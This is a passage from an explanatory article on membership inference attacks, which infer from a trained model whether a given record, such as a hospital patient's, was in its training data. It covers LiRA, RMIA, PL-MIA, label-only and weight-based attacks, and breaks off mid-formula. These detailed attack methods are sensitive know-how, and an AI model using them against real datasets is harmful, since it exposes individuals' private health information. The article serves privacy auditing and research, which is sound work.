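# Membership inference from a finished model: what its final parameters reveal about the training data, and how differential privacy limits it

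## What does someone who holds only the finished model see, and what are they trying to learn?

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a particular record tries to work out from a trained machine-learning model whether that record was in its training data. This can work because training tends to fit a model more closely to its training records than to similar records it wasn't trained on. Researchers study these attacks both as a threat and as a way to measure how much a model leaks about its training data. The main provable defence is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what a training procedure produces.

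Suppose a hospital trains a diagnostic classifier on the records of 10,000 patients and publishes the finished model so that other clinics can run it. The classifier takes a scan or a set of laboratory values and returns a probability for each possible diagnosis. An outsider downloads the model. They also have one patient's record, perhaps from an insurance file, and want to know whether that patient was among the 10,000.

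Even when the outsider already knows a lot about a patient, the harm in learning that the patient's record was used for training depends on how the hospital chose its patients. If it trained on everyone it admitted, membership shows only that the patient was once admitted, but if every training patient had the same disease, membership reveals that this patient had it too. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a model that sets the dose of a medicine for one illness. Such data may have no field for the illness, since every row would have the same value, so a record may not reveal the illness until someone learns which dataset it came from. The Munich Center for Machine Learning, writing about cancer-detection models in *Study Reveals Privacy Risks in Medical AI* (2026), likewise says that knowing a model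 contains someone's data can be enough to hurt that person if the information reaches the wrong hands. Membership inference also matters because, according to Gaucher, Linder and colleagues (2026) in *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks*, it is the simplest meaningful privacy attack, and its success often points to worse problems, such as the recovery of training records the attacker never had.

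The idea is older than its use on neural networks. Geneticists who compare people with a disease to people without it have often published only pooled figures, such as the frequency of each genetic variant in each group, partly to mask the individuals. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that pooling does not mask them. Their test takes one person's genotype and computes, at each position on the genome,

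D = |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|

where Y is the person's own variant frequency (0, ½ or 1), Pop is the frequency in a reference population of similar ancestry, and M is the frequency in the pool. D is positive when the person lies closer to the pool than to the reference population. One position tells the tester almost nothing, but the test adds up hundreds of thousands of them, and if the person is in the pool the tiny shifts lean the same way. In laboratory mixtures of DNA from more than 40 people, it picked out every contributor with no false positives, even where each person had supplied well under 1% of the DNA. Shokri and colleagues regard membership inference as essentially the same problem, with a model in place of the published frequencies.

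### What a training run leaves behind

A neural network is a long formula with anywhere from thousands to many billions of adjustable numbers, called its *parameters* or *weights*. Training is the search for good values, guided by the *loss*, which measures how wrong the model is on a given record. For classifiers, the loss is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021, *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*). If the hospital's model gives a patient's true diagnosis a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.05 it is 3.0.

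The *gradient* of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Training draws a random batch of records B, averages their gradients, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · (1/|B|) · Σ ∇ℓ(θₜ; x, y)

Here θₜ stands for all the parameters after t steps, (x, y) is a record in the batch with its correct label, ℓ is the loss, ∇ℓ its gradient, and η a small constant called the learning rate. The trainer then draws another batch and repeats. With 10,000 patients and batches of 100, one pass through the data takes 100 updates. Fifty passes take 5,000 updates, and each patient's record contributes to about fifty of them. The hospital publishes only the last of the 5,000 resulting versions of the model.

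A published weight file holds the final values of the parameters, usually with a description of the architecture (the layout of the formula that the numbers fill in). It does not hold the patients' records, the order of the batches, earlier versions of the model (called checkpoints when saved), or the random noise that privacy-preserving training adds at each step. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) gives a noisy training algorithm that selects batches, computes gradients and adds noise inside a loop, then returns only the last set of parameters.

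The parts of training that the outsider can't see all helped shape the final parameters, which they can examine directly. They can run the model on any input, read its activations (the intermediate values inside the network), and compute the loss and gradient for any labelled record. No server counts or limits their attempts.

### Two meanings of "black-box"

The standard vocabulary for what an attacker can see is a trap, because two groups of researchers use the same words for different things.

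In papers that attack models, "black-box" usually means that the attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs. Shokri and colleagues attacked models on Google's and Amazon's platforms this way. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) also uses the term to mean that the attacker can see the model's outputs but not its parameters. Under this definition, anyone who has downloaded the weights is a "white-box" attacker.

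Auditors of differentially private training often use "white-box" and "black-box" differently. An audit runs real attacks against a training procedure to check its privacy guarantee, and the strongest attackers in such work watch the training as it happens. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), for example, assumes an adversary who can see every update to the model. Someone who sees only the final model looks restricted by comparison, so Annamalai and De Cristofaro apply "black-box" to an attacker who receives all the final parameters and would be called white-box elsewhere. The usage probably survives partly because their audit, despite having the weights, computes only the loss on the target record, which an attacker could often get by querying the model.

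In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025) note the clash and use "end-to-end" instead. "White-box" is also used inconsistently. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, Wu and Cao (2025) extend it to an attacker who has the whole training set, then point out that such an attacker would have nothing left to infer.

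Naming the type of access is safer. With *query access*, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the model's outputs. With *weight access*, the attacker sees the final parameters. The attacker sees no intermediate models in the *hidden-state setting* and all of them in the *full-state setting*.

| Attacker | What they see | Usual name in attack papers | Usual name in audits |
|---|---|---|---|
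| Query access | Outputs for inputs of their choice | Black-box | Black-box |
| Weight access, hidden-state setting | The final parameters and anything computable from them | White-box | Black-box |
| Full-state setting | Every intermediate model or update, and the final model | White-box | White-box |

The outsider with the hospital's file belongs in the middle row, and from here on "the attacker" means that person unless the text names another. This attacker's position is realistic. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) observes that most practical deployments reveal only the final model, although the standard privacy analysis assumes that the trainer publishes every intermediate model. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) notes that a trainer can often enforce the hidden-state setting by not publishing checkpoints.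 The exception is federated learning, in which several parties train one model together and exchange updates as they go. If the hospital had trained its classifier jointly with three others, each partner could have seen intermediate models.

### What the attacker already knows

Nearly all of this research assumes that the attacker has the model file and an exact, complete copy of the target record, including its correct label. For the hospital, that record is the patient's scan or laboratory values, in the form the model takes as input, plus the true diagnosis. Someone who knows only a patient's name and age cannot run these attacks.

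For most attacks, the attacker also needs to know how the hospital trained the model. The architecture usually comes with the weights, and a paper or code repository may describe the rest. Shokri and colleagues also allow for an attacker who lacks these details but can use the same training service as the model's owner. Many attacks also require other records from the same population, so that the attacker can train their own models and learn how such models behave with and without a given record. For the hospital's model, these records might come from a public collection of similar scans. Shokri and colleagues also consider less informative data, such as general statistics on how often each value occurs, or a noisy copy of the training set.

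The assumption most generous to the attacker is that they know the other 9,999 training records and are unsure only about the last. Hardly any real outsider knows this much, but researchers assume it because it isolates the uncertainty about that one record and comes closest to the worst case that differential privacy guards against.

### The membership game

To compare attacks, researchers define success through a game between the attacker and a challenger, who trains the model. Carlini and colleagues' version runs as follows.

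1. The challenger draws a training set at random from some population and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads they pick a random record from the training set. On tails they draw a fresh record from the same population, one that is not in the training set.
3. The challenger hands the attacker the record, its label and access to the model, but not the result of the coin flip.
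4. The attacker guesses "member" or "non-member", and wins if the guess matches the coin.

Carlini and colleagues give their attacker query access. An attacker with weight access instead receives the parameters θ from the challenger, and the attack becomes a function A(x, y, θ), as in *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024). In practice the function returns a score, and the attacker says "member" when the score reaches a chosen threshold.

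In the second step, both kinds of record must come from the same population, or the attacker could win without learning anything about training. If the non-members came from a different hospital with a different scanner, for example, the attacker could score well just by recognising the scanner.

A success rate also depends on what stays fixed while the game repeats. Ye and colleagues distinguish four versions, and their results are not interchangeable, though people call all of them "attack success". In the first, everything is fresh each time, so the result is an average over models and patients. The second fixes the model and measures how much that one model leaks, which is what a hospital would want to know before publishing a finished classifier. The third suits a patient deciding whether to contribute data. It fixes their record and repeatedly retrains the model on fresh data, with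 and without the record. The fourth also fixes the rest of the training set.

### Counting hits and false alarms

An attack can err in two ways, so one number rarely describes it. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of members that it calls members, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of non-members that it calls members. A stricter threshold for calling an example a member generally lowers both. Many papers summarise performance across all thresholds with the *AUC*, the chance that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member (ties count as half). Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

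Averages of this kind can hide the cases that matter. Carlini and colleagues describe a pair of attacks that can be adapted to the hospital's 10,000 training patients and 10,000 similar people who were not in the data. The first attack names ten people as members, is right about all ten, and calls everyone else a non-member. The second guesses almost at random, labeling 5,005 of the members and 4,995 of the non-members as members.

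| | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Correct answers out of 20,000 | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten certain identifications | 10 | 0 | 10,010 | 50.05% | 0.5005 |
| Slightly loaded coin | 5,005 | 4,995 | 10,010 | 50.05% | 0.5005 |

The two attacks have the same accuracy and the same AUC, both barely better than guessing. Yet the first exposes ten patients with certainty, while the second produces nothing anyone could act on. This difference is visible in their error rates. The first attack has a TPR of 0.1% with no false positives, while the second has a TPR of 50.05% with an FPR of 49.95%.

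Averages can also overstate how well an attack identifies members. Carlini and colleagues tried a simple attack, which takes a low loss as a sign of membership, on a model trained to recognise small photographs. The attack was 60% accurate overall, but among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been surest of membership, it was right only 48% of the time. Its accuracy came largely from identifying non-members. At an FPR of 0.1%, its TPR was zero.

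Their remedy was to report the TPR at a fixed, very low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. The field has largely adopted it; *LeakBoost* (2026) calls it the convention and gives the AUC only as a supplement. Even at an FPR of 0.1%, an attack wrongly flags ten of every 10,000 non-members tested, so how far to trust a positive result depends on what share of the candidates were members. The choice of measure matters for medical models, where Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026, *Nature*) found that aggregate figures can severely understate the risk to individual patients.

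## How can a model's response to one record show that it was trained on it?

The hospital's training run adjusts the model about fifty times for each patient's record, each time towards a lower loss on that record. Most of each adjustment also helps the model diagnose similar patients, but part of it fits details specific to that record, such as a smudge on the scan or a doctor's wrong diagnosis. Patients outside the training data don't benefit from that part, so the model's loss tends to be lower on records it was trained on.

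### One threshold for everyone

The *generalization gap* is the mean loss on new records from the same population minus the mean loss on the training records. A model *overfits* when this gap is large. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2018) proved in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* that the gap translates directly into attack success. They measure success by the *membership advantage*, the TPR minus the FPR, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1.

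Their simplest attack assumes that the loss never exceeds some maximum B. The attacker computes the loss ℓ on the target record, answers "non-member" with probability ℓ/B, and otherwise answers "member". Averaged over many records, the chance of a "non-member" answer is then just the mean loss divided by B, which gives

advantage = (mean loss on non-members − mean loss on members) / B = generalization gap / B

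If the loss is 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one, then B = 1 and the attack labels a patient a member whenever the model gets the diagnosis right. Suppose the hospital's classifier correctly diagnoses 98% of its training patients and 88% of new ones. The attack then has a TPR of 98%, an FPR of 88% and an advantage of 0.10. This is better than guessing, but too weak to show that a particular patient was in the training data.

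Later papers usually test a version that calls a record a member if its loss is below a fixed threshold. Yeom and colleagues analysed a similar attack on models that predict a number and make normally distributed errors. If the errors on new records are twice as spread out as those on training records, their formula gives an advantage of about 0.32. The advantage is 0 when the spreads are equal and approaches 1 as the ratio between them grows.

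A large gap is therefore enough to make an attack possible, but an attack can also work without one. Yeom and colleagues also designed a malicious training algorithm that plants membership information in the model's answers to secret queries while leaving its ordinary predictions almost unchanged. Even in honestly trained models, the gap can be a poor guide to vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues found image classifiers with identical gaps between training and test accuracy, one of which was 100 times more vulnerable than another.

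The bigger problem with a single threshold is that some records are harder to predict than others. Any competent model may have a loss of 0.02 on a typical case of pneumonia, whether or not it trained on that patient's record. On an unusual case, the loss may be 0.7 for models that never trained on it and 0.05 for models that did. A threshold of 0.03 would flag the typical record, although its low loss is almost no evidence of membership, and miss the unusual one, although a loss of 0.05 on that record is strong evidence.

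Carlini and colleagues saw this pattern in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained 1,024 models on random subsets of it and compared each image's losses with and without that image in the training set. How high the loss was without the image varied separately from how far training on the image could lower it. Models learned some outliers easily, while some images that looked typical stayed hard to fit. A global threshold applies the same cutoff to all of these images, which is why the low-loss attack on their example model was better at ruling images out than at identifying members.

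### Learning from models with known members

An attacker can train other models on known records to learn how a model's outputs differ between records it was trained on and records it wasn't. Shokri and colleagues introduced these *reference models*, which they called shadow models. The attacker trains each one in the same way as the target, on similar records. The attacker then runs it on its own training records and on an equal number of others, and labels each set of output probabilities "in" or "out". The attacker uses these labelled examples to train attack classifiers to distinguish "in" from "out", with one classifier for each class the target can predict.

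One of their tests resembles the hospital example. Google's service trained a model on 10,000 Texas hospital stays to predict which of 100 main procedures a patient had. The model was correct for 66% of its training patients and 51% of new ones. The attack used only ten reference models and was tested on equal numbers of members and non-members. When it labeled a patient a member, it was correct more than 70% of the time for half of the procedures, and more than 85% of the time for more than twenty procedures.

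An attacker without any similar records can sometimes make them up. Shokri and colleagues started from random records, changed a few values at a time, and kept the changes that made the target model more confident. They then trained the reference models on these records. Against a Google-trained model of shopping habits, using made-up records instead of real ones lowered the attack's accuracy only from 94% to 90%. They warned that the search could fail for high-resolution images, which have too many possible inputs to explore, so it would be less useful against a hospital model that reads scans.

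This attack still reaches the same conclusion about two patients if they have the same diagnosis and the model gives them the same probabilities. It relies on what members' outputs look like in general, without estimating what the model would have predicted for each patient if it hadn't been trained on their record. When Carlini and colleagues retested the attack on CIFAR-10, it identified 0.3% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. To do much better, an attacker has to calibrate the test separately for each record.

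### The best possible test

The attacker is choosing between two hypotheses, one in which the hospital trained on the target record ("in") and one in which it didn't ("out"). Statisticians have known since 1933 what the best test for such a choice looks like. According to the *Neyman–Pearson lemma*, among all tests with a given false positive rate, the highest true positive rate belongs to the test that says "member" when the *likelihood ratio*

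Λ = p(evidence | in) / p(evidence | out)

exceeds a threshold chosen to give that false positive rate.

Each outcome that the attacker treats as a sign of membership adds its "out" probability to the FPR and its "in" probability to the TPR. To get the highest TPR within a fixed limit on the FPR, the attacker therefore starts with the outcomes that have the highest ratio of "in" to "out" probability and continues down the list until the FPR reaches the limit.

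Ideally, a test would use the entire trained model as evidence, but nobody can calculate how probable its millions of parameters are with or without the target record in the training data. Carlini and colleagues instead used one number, the model's loss on that record. The Neyman–Pearson lemma then guarantees the best test only among those that use this number alone, so an attack that also used gradients might in principle do better.

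### The likelihood ratio attack

Their *likelihood ratio attack*, or LiRA, uses reference models to estimate the two probabilities for each target record. The full version works as follows.

1. The attacker draws many random datasets from the population and trains a reference model on each. Half of the datasets include the target record.
2. They run every reference model on the target record, note the probability p that it gives to the correct answer, and rescale it as φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).
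3. They fit one normal distribution to the values from the "in" models and another to those from the "out" models. Each fit needs only a mean and a variance.
4. They run the target model on the record, rescale its probability in the same way, and divide the height of the "in" curve at that point by the height of the "out" curve.
5. If this ratio exceeds the threshold, they call the record a member.

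The second step, rescaling the probability, matters a good deal because a normal curve doesn't fit probabilities, which cluster near 0 and 1, or losses, which cluster near zero with a long tail. The rescaled value can be any real number, and in practice its distribution is close to normal. It carries the same information as the loss, because the loss is −log p.

The normal curves let the attacker estimate the probability of rare events from a modest number of models. An FPR of 0.1% means one false positive per thousand "out" models on average. An attack by Ye and colleagues, from the same period as LiRA, instead counts how many "out" models give a loss as low as the target's. With N such models, it cannot target an FPR below 1/N, which is about 0.4% for 256 models. A fitted curve extends beyond the values the attacker has seen, but using it requires assuming that its tail has the right shape.

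### Two patients with the same loss

Suppose the hospital's model assigns a probability of 0.97 to each of two patients' true diagnoses, so the loss is 0.030 for both. The first patient has an unusual scan and the second has a typical one. The attacker has trained reference models and fitted the curves. For simplicity, every curve has a standard deviation of 1 on the rescaled axis. The means are invented for illustration.

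| | Unusual scan | Textbook scan |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the "out" curve (equivalent loss) | 0 (0.69) | 4.0 (0.018) |
| Mean of the "in" curve (equivalent loss) | 3.0 (0.049) | 4.3 (0.013) |
| Likelihood ratio for the observed loss of 0.030 | 375 | 0.82 |
| For an FPR of 0.1%, flag losses below | 0.044 | 0.0008 |
| Resulting TPR | 46% | 0.26% |

A probability of 0.97 becomes φ = log(0.97/0.03) = 3.48. For curves with a standard deviation of 1, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio simplifies to

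log Λ = (μ_in − μ_out) · φ − (μ_in² − μ_out²) / 2

For the first patient, the natural log of the likelihood ratio is 3 × 3.48 − 4.5 = 5.93, so the observed loss is about 375 times as likely if the patient was a member, which is strong evidence of membership. For the second patient, the same loss gives 0.3 × 3.48 − 1.245 = −0.20. The loss is then 0.82 times as likely if the patient was a member, which is very slight evidence against membership.

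The attacker sets the threshold using 3.09, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds once in a thousand tries. The unusual patient's "out" curve has mean 0, so the attacker flags any φ above 3.09, which corresponds to a ratio above 118. The observed φ of 3.48 is above this threshold. If the patient really was a member, φ would exceed 3.09 about 46% of the time, according to the "in" curve. For the textbook patient, the threshold rises to 7.09, which even a member would exceed only about once in 400 tries.

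LiRA usually applies one cut-off on Λ to all records, rather than a separate one for each patient. If the attacker knew the curves exactly, this would be the best policy on average, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. A cut-off of 118 would practically never flag the textbook patient, and would leave the false positives for records where accepting them correctly identifies more of the training data. However, the curves are estimates, and an estimated spread that is too small can produce an enormous ratio by accident.

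### What LiRA achieved, and what it cost

LiRA was a large advance in 2021. Carlini and colleagues reported that it had ten times the power of earlier attacks at low false positive rates, though the gain varied with the rate and the dataset. On CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 0.001%, LiRA found 2.2% of members and the best earlier attacks found about 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% and the earlier attacks 2.2%, about a fourfold gain. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, the gain was about twelvefold at 0.001% and about fourfold at 0.1%.

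They also added the attack's components one at a time to see how much each helped, again on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 0.1%. Replacing the global loss threshold with a separate one for each image, based on average "in" and "out" losses, raised the TPR from zero to 1.7%. Rescaling raised it to 1.9%, and fitting normal curves raised it to 5.6%. Testing several versions of each image raised it to 8.4%. Trainers often show a model mirrored or slightly shifted copies of its training images, so the attacker can query those copies too and combine the evidence.

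The attack requires training many reference models. Carlini and colleagues used 256 for most datasets and 64 for ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Adding more models beyond 64 helped less, and with fewer than 64 it was better to estimate one shared spread for all records than a separate one for each. Each CIFAR model took six minutes to train, so training 256 of them one after another takes about a day. An attacker who knows all the targets beforehand can use the same models for every target by arranging the training sets so that each target appears in half of them.

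The reference models don't have to match the target exactly. In one test the attack did just as well when the attacker's records had no overlap with the target's training data, as is likely for someone outside the hospital. Using models with a different architecture lowered the TPR against one well-known image classifier from 5% to 4%. The attack's success fell more when the attacker guessed wrong about which altered copies of the records the trainer had used, or drew records from a different source, as would be the case with scans from another country's hospitals.

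### Training the models before choosing the target

The full attack has an awkward requirement. Half of the reference models must include the target record, so whenever a new patient comes up the attacker has to train again. Carlini and colleagues call this the *online* attack. Their *offline* version uses only "out" models, which the attacker can train once and apply to anyone. Without an "in" curve there is no ratio to compute, and the attacker asks instead how surprising the target model's confidence would be if the record had been absent:

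score = probability that an "out" model gives a lower φ than the target model does

The score is 0.9997 for the patient with the unusual scan, and only about one "out" model in 4,000 would be so confident. The score for the textbook patient is 0.30.

Published results differ on how much weaker the offline attack is than the online one. In the original tests it was nearly as good, with a TPR of 7.1% against 8.4% on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 0.1%. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, ran the published code and got much weaker results, as they report two other groups had done. With 127 "out" models, offline LiRA found 1.4% of CIFAR-10 members at an FPR of 0.01%, while the online attack, with another 127 "in" models, found 3.4%. The later figures are safer to rely on, since several groups have independently got similar results.

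The offline version saves less work than it might seem for an outsider testing a single patient, because they need a set of reference models either way. It is more useful when someone wants to test thousands of people or keeps getting new people to test.

### Comparing the patient with other patients

Zarifzadeh and colleagues set out to make do with far fewer models. Their *robust membership inference attack*, RMIA, replaces the question "was this record in or out?" with many smaller ones: is the trained model better explained by the target record x having been in the training data, or by some random other record z having been there in its place? By Bayes' rule, the probability of the model given x is proportional to the probability that the model gives to x's correct answer, divided by the average probability that models of this kind give to it. The likelihood ratio between the two records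 is then

LR(x, z) = [p(x) / p̄(x)] ÷ [p(z) / p̄(z)]

where p is the target model's probability for the correct answer and p̄ is the average over the reference models. The attacker computes this for a few thousand records z from the population that were not in the training data. The final score is the share of them for which LR(x, z) reaches a chosen value γ, which is at least 1.

For the patient with the unusual scan, the reference models give the correct diagnosis an average probability of about 0.71 if half of them were trained on the record. The target model's probability is 0.97, which is 1.37 times as high. For the patient with the textbook scan, the reference average is already 0.97, so the ratio is 1.00. Among patients who were not in the training data, ratios near 1 are common and 1.37 is rare. If 1.37 exceeds the ratios of 2,490 out of 2,500 such patients, the score with γ = 1 is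 0.996. This method relies less on reference models than LiRA does, because the comparison group shows directly how large a jump in confidence can arise by chance.

The method needs little compute because it estimates only one average per record, while LiRA estimates two means and two spreads. It can also run offline, in which case the attacker averages over "out" models only and scales the result up to account for the higher probabilities that "in" models would have given.

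The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 members that each attack found at an FPR of 0.01% in tests by Zarifzadeh and colleagues. In the last row, the offline attacks used 127 reference models and the online attack used 254.

| Reference models | LiRA, offline | LiRA, online | RMIA, offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48% | not possible | 1.19% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 0.76% | 1.71% |
| 4 | 0.97% | 1.38% | 2.91% |
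| 127 or 254 | 1.37% | 3.39% | 4.18% |

With four models, RMIA's AUC was 0.710, almost as high as the 0.717 it reached with 127. An attacker can therefore get nearly all of RMIA's average performance by training only a few models. Training more still helps at low false positive rates, where an attacker can be confident about individuals. RMIA worked about as well with 2,500 comparison records as with 25,000.

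### Pairwise likelihood ratios and other recent work

*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes LiRA as the primary benchmark for newer methods. Niu, Yun and colleagues (2026) present the most developed of these in *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios*. They noticed that LiRA and RMIA each discard information that the other keeps.

Models trained on a record tend to give it more similar scores than models that weren't, so the "in" curve is usually narrower as well as higher up the scale. LiRA's ratio takes into account this difference in spread, which RMIA loses by averaging. However, LiRA doesn't compare the record with other records, as RMIA does. RMIA counts each of these comparisons only as a win or a loss, regardless of the margin.

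PL-MIA computes LiRA's log-ratio for the target and for every comparison record, then takes the difference between the target's ratio and each of the others. It converts each difference into a *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least that large if the target were a non-member. It then averages tan((0.5 − p) · π) over all the comparisons. This function is 0 at p = 0.5, about 32 at p = 0.01 and about 318 at p = 0.001, so a few very strong comparisons can outweigh many inconclusive ones. In theory, flagging scores above 318 gives an FPR of 0.1%. The theory assumes that the comparisons are independent, but they all involve the same target record. In the tests, the attack produced fewer false positives than the nominal rate.

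With 254 reference models, half of them trained on the record being tested, PL-MIA found 16.8% of CIFAR-100 members at an FPR of 0.01%, against 12.7% for RMIA and 11.6% for LiRA. On CIFAR-10 it found 4.45% against RMIA's 4.35%, a difference well within the variation between target models. The improvement was greater for decision trees trained on shopping records, which are closer than images to a table of laboratory values. With the deepest trees, PL-MIA found 31% of members at the same FPR, while RMIA found 23% and LiRA under 4%.

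Most of the benefit seems to come from combining LiRA's ratio with a comparison group. On CIFAR-100 in the offline setting, that step alone raised the TPR at zero observed false positives from 1.5% to 12.3%, and the more elaborate way of combining p-values added only another 0.3 percentage points. PL-MIA also needs many models to outperform RMIA. With four models, it found practically no CIFAR-100 members at an FPR of 0.01%, while RMIA found 3.8%. PL-MIA was still behind with sixteen models but ahead with sixty-four. RMIA is therefore still the better choice for someone who can train only a few models.

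Other researchers are trying to avoid training reference models. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026) describes a method that estimates a probability distribution around the target model's own parameters and uses it in place of reference models. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) still names retraining as the main obstacle to using reference-model attacks routinely on large models.

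Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, go further and treat the computing an attack needs as a reason to worry less. They rate any attack that needs two or more extra models as high-cost, and argue that an attack is disproportionate once it takes as much computing as training the target did. LiRA fails this standard, and RMIA meets it only in the form that needs the least computing. The argument is persuasive for a model that cost millions to train, but it is little reassurance for the hospital, because a classifier trained on 10,000 records may need so little computing that a determined outsider could train hundreds of copies.

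### When the model returns only a label

An attacker can still learn something from a service that returns a diagnosis without probabilities. The crudest method, used by Yeom and colleagues, is to call a patient a member whenever the diagnosis is correct. Zhu, Guo and colleagues explain a subtler one in *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (2024), which is to make many slight alterations to the record and see how readily the label changes. Overconfident models tend to change their labels less readily around records they trained on, so a label that rarely changes suggests a member. These *label-only* attacks can match the average accuracy of attacks that use probabilities, but in 2021 Carlini and colleagues left open whether they also work at low false positive rates. Withholding the probabilities does not protect a hospital that publishes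 its model's weights, because anyone with the weights can compute the probabilities.

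## Do the weights reveal more than the model's answers?

Access to the weights is at least as useful to an attacker as query access, but it is less obvious whether it is more useful. LiRA, RMIA and PL-MIA use only the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, not its gradients, activations or parameters. According to an influential theoretical result from 2019, leaving these out does not weaken the attacks.

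### The argument that the loss is enough

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, start from the randomness of training. The same records can lead to different final parameters θ, because the batches come in random order. They assume that the probability of ending at θ is

p(θ | training records) ∝ exp(−(1/T) · Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ))

where the sum runs over the training records. Parameters with a low total loss are the most likely, and the constant T, called the temperature, sets how widely the probability spreads around them.

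Suppose the attacker knows the other 9,999 training records and wants to test for one more, z = (x, y). Let p_out(θ) be the distribution of the parameters when the hospital trains without z. Including z adds one term to the sum, which multiplies p_out(θ) by exp(−ℓ(θ; z)/T). Rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives

p_in(θ) = p_out(θ) · exp(−ℓ(θ; z)/T) / ∫ p_out(t) · exp(−ℓ(t; z)/T) dt

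In the likelihood ratio p_in(θ) / p_out(θ), the factor p_out(θ) cancels. Taking logarithms leaves

log Λ = (τ(z) − ℓ(θ; z)) / T, with τ(z) = −T · log ∫ p_out(t) · exp(−ℓ(t; z)/T) dt

The integral covers all the models the hospital might have produced without z, so τ(z) is a kind of average of their losses on z, weighted towards the lowest. It does not depend on the model the hospital actually published. The published parameters enter only through ℓ(θ; z), which an attacker can get by querying the model. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test does better than one that compares this loss with τ(z). For an attacker who doesn't know the other records, Sablayrolles and colleagues average over the possible training sets and reach the same conclusion.

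The formula is close to what LiRA does in practice. Suppose T is 0.1 and the loss is 0.03 on each of the two patients from the earlier example. If τ is 0.60 for the patient with the unusual scan, log Λ is 5.7 and the evidence favours membership by about 300 to 1. If τ is 0.02 for the textbook patient, Λ is about 0.9, which is almost no evidence either way. The attacker needs reference models to estimate τ but does not need the target's weights.

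The same paper also describes an attack that uses the parameters. It checks whether they differ from those of a model trained on other data in the direction that the target record would have pushed them. On a simple linear classifier of trucks and boats, with 400 images, half of them members, this attack was 57.0% accurate, compared with 54.4% for a loss threshold. The result is consistent with the theorem, because the loss attack used one threshold for every image instead of a separate τ for each. The result can't be extended to neural networks, because two networks can compute the same function with very different parameters.

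Jebreel and colleagues still cited the theorem in 2026 as a reason to study only attacks with query access.

### Why ordinary training breaks the assumption

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, reply that hardly anyone trains models in a way that fits the assumed distribution. That distribution describes a training procedure that adds its own carefully scaled noise and shrinks the learning rate to zero. The hospital used ordinary batch training, called stochastic gradient descent, which keeps a sizeable learning rate, stops after a limited number of steps, and gets its randomness from the choice of batches.

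The difference matters because it affects where the parameters are likely to end up. Suppose training has settled near a low point θ* of the loss and the parameters fluctuate around it. The *Hessian* H, the table of the loss's second derivatives, describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Under the 2019 assumption, the parameters move less far from θ* in the steep directions. With batch training, the gradients also vary more from batch to batch in those directions, and the extra noise roughly offsets the stronger pull back towards θ*. To a first approximation, the parameters then scatter equally far in every direction, so the probability of ending at θ depends on its distance from θ*, which the loss alone doesn't determine.

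The attacker's question becomes one of location. Training with the target record would settle near one low point, θ*_in, and training without it near another, θ*_out. Which of them are the published parameters closer to? Suri and colleagues answer this with two vectors:

u = H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ; z) and v = H⁻¹∇L₀(θ)

Here L₀ is the summed loss on the other training records divided by n, the size of the training set. The vector v estimates the displacement of the published parameters from θ*_out, and −u/n estimates the shift from θ*_out to θ*_in that the target record would cause. Their *inverse Hessian attack* (IHA) gives the record the score

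score = ℓ(θ; z)/(1 + μ) − (1/η) · (I₁ + I₂ + I₃ + I₄)

where η is the learning rate and μ the momentum, a setting that carries part of each update over into the next.

- **I₂ ≈ 2u·v** measures direction. It is negative when the published parameters lie away from θ*_out on the side towards which the record would pull them, and this raises the score.
- **I₁ ≈ |u|²/n** measures the size of that pull. It puts the break-even point halfway between the two low points.
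- **I₃ and I₄** are corrections for weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. They are usually negligible.
- **The loss** enters with a plus sign, which looks backwards. However, I₁ + I₂ tends to grow with the loss, and quickly enough that a high loss still lowers the score overall.

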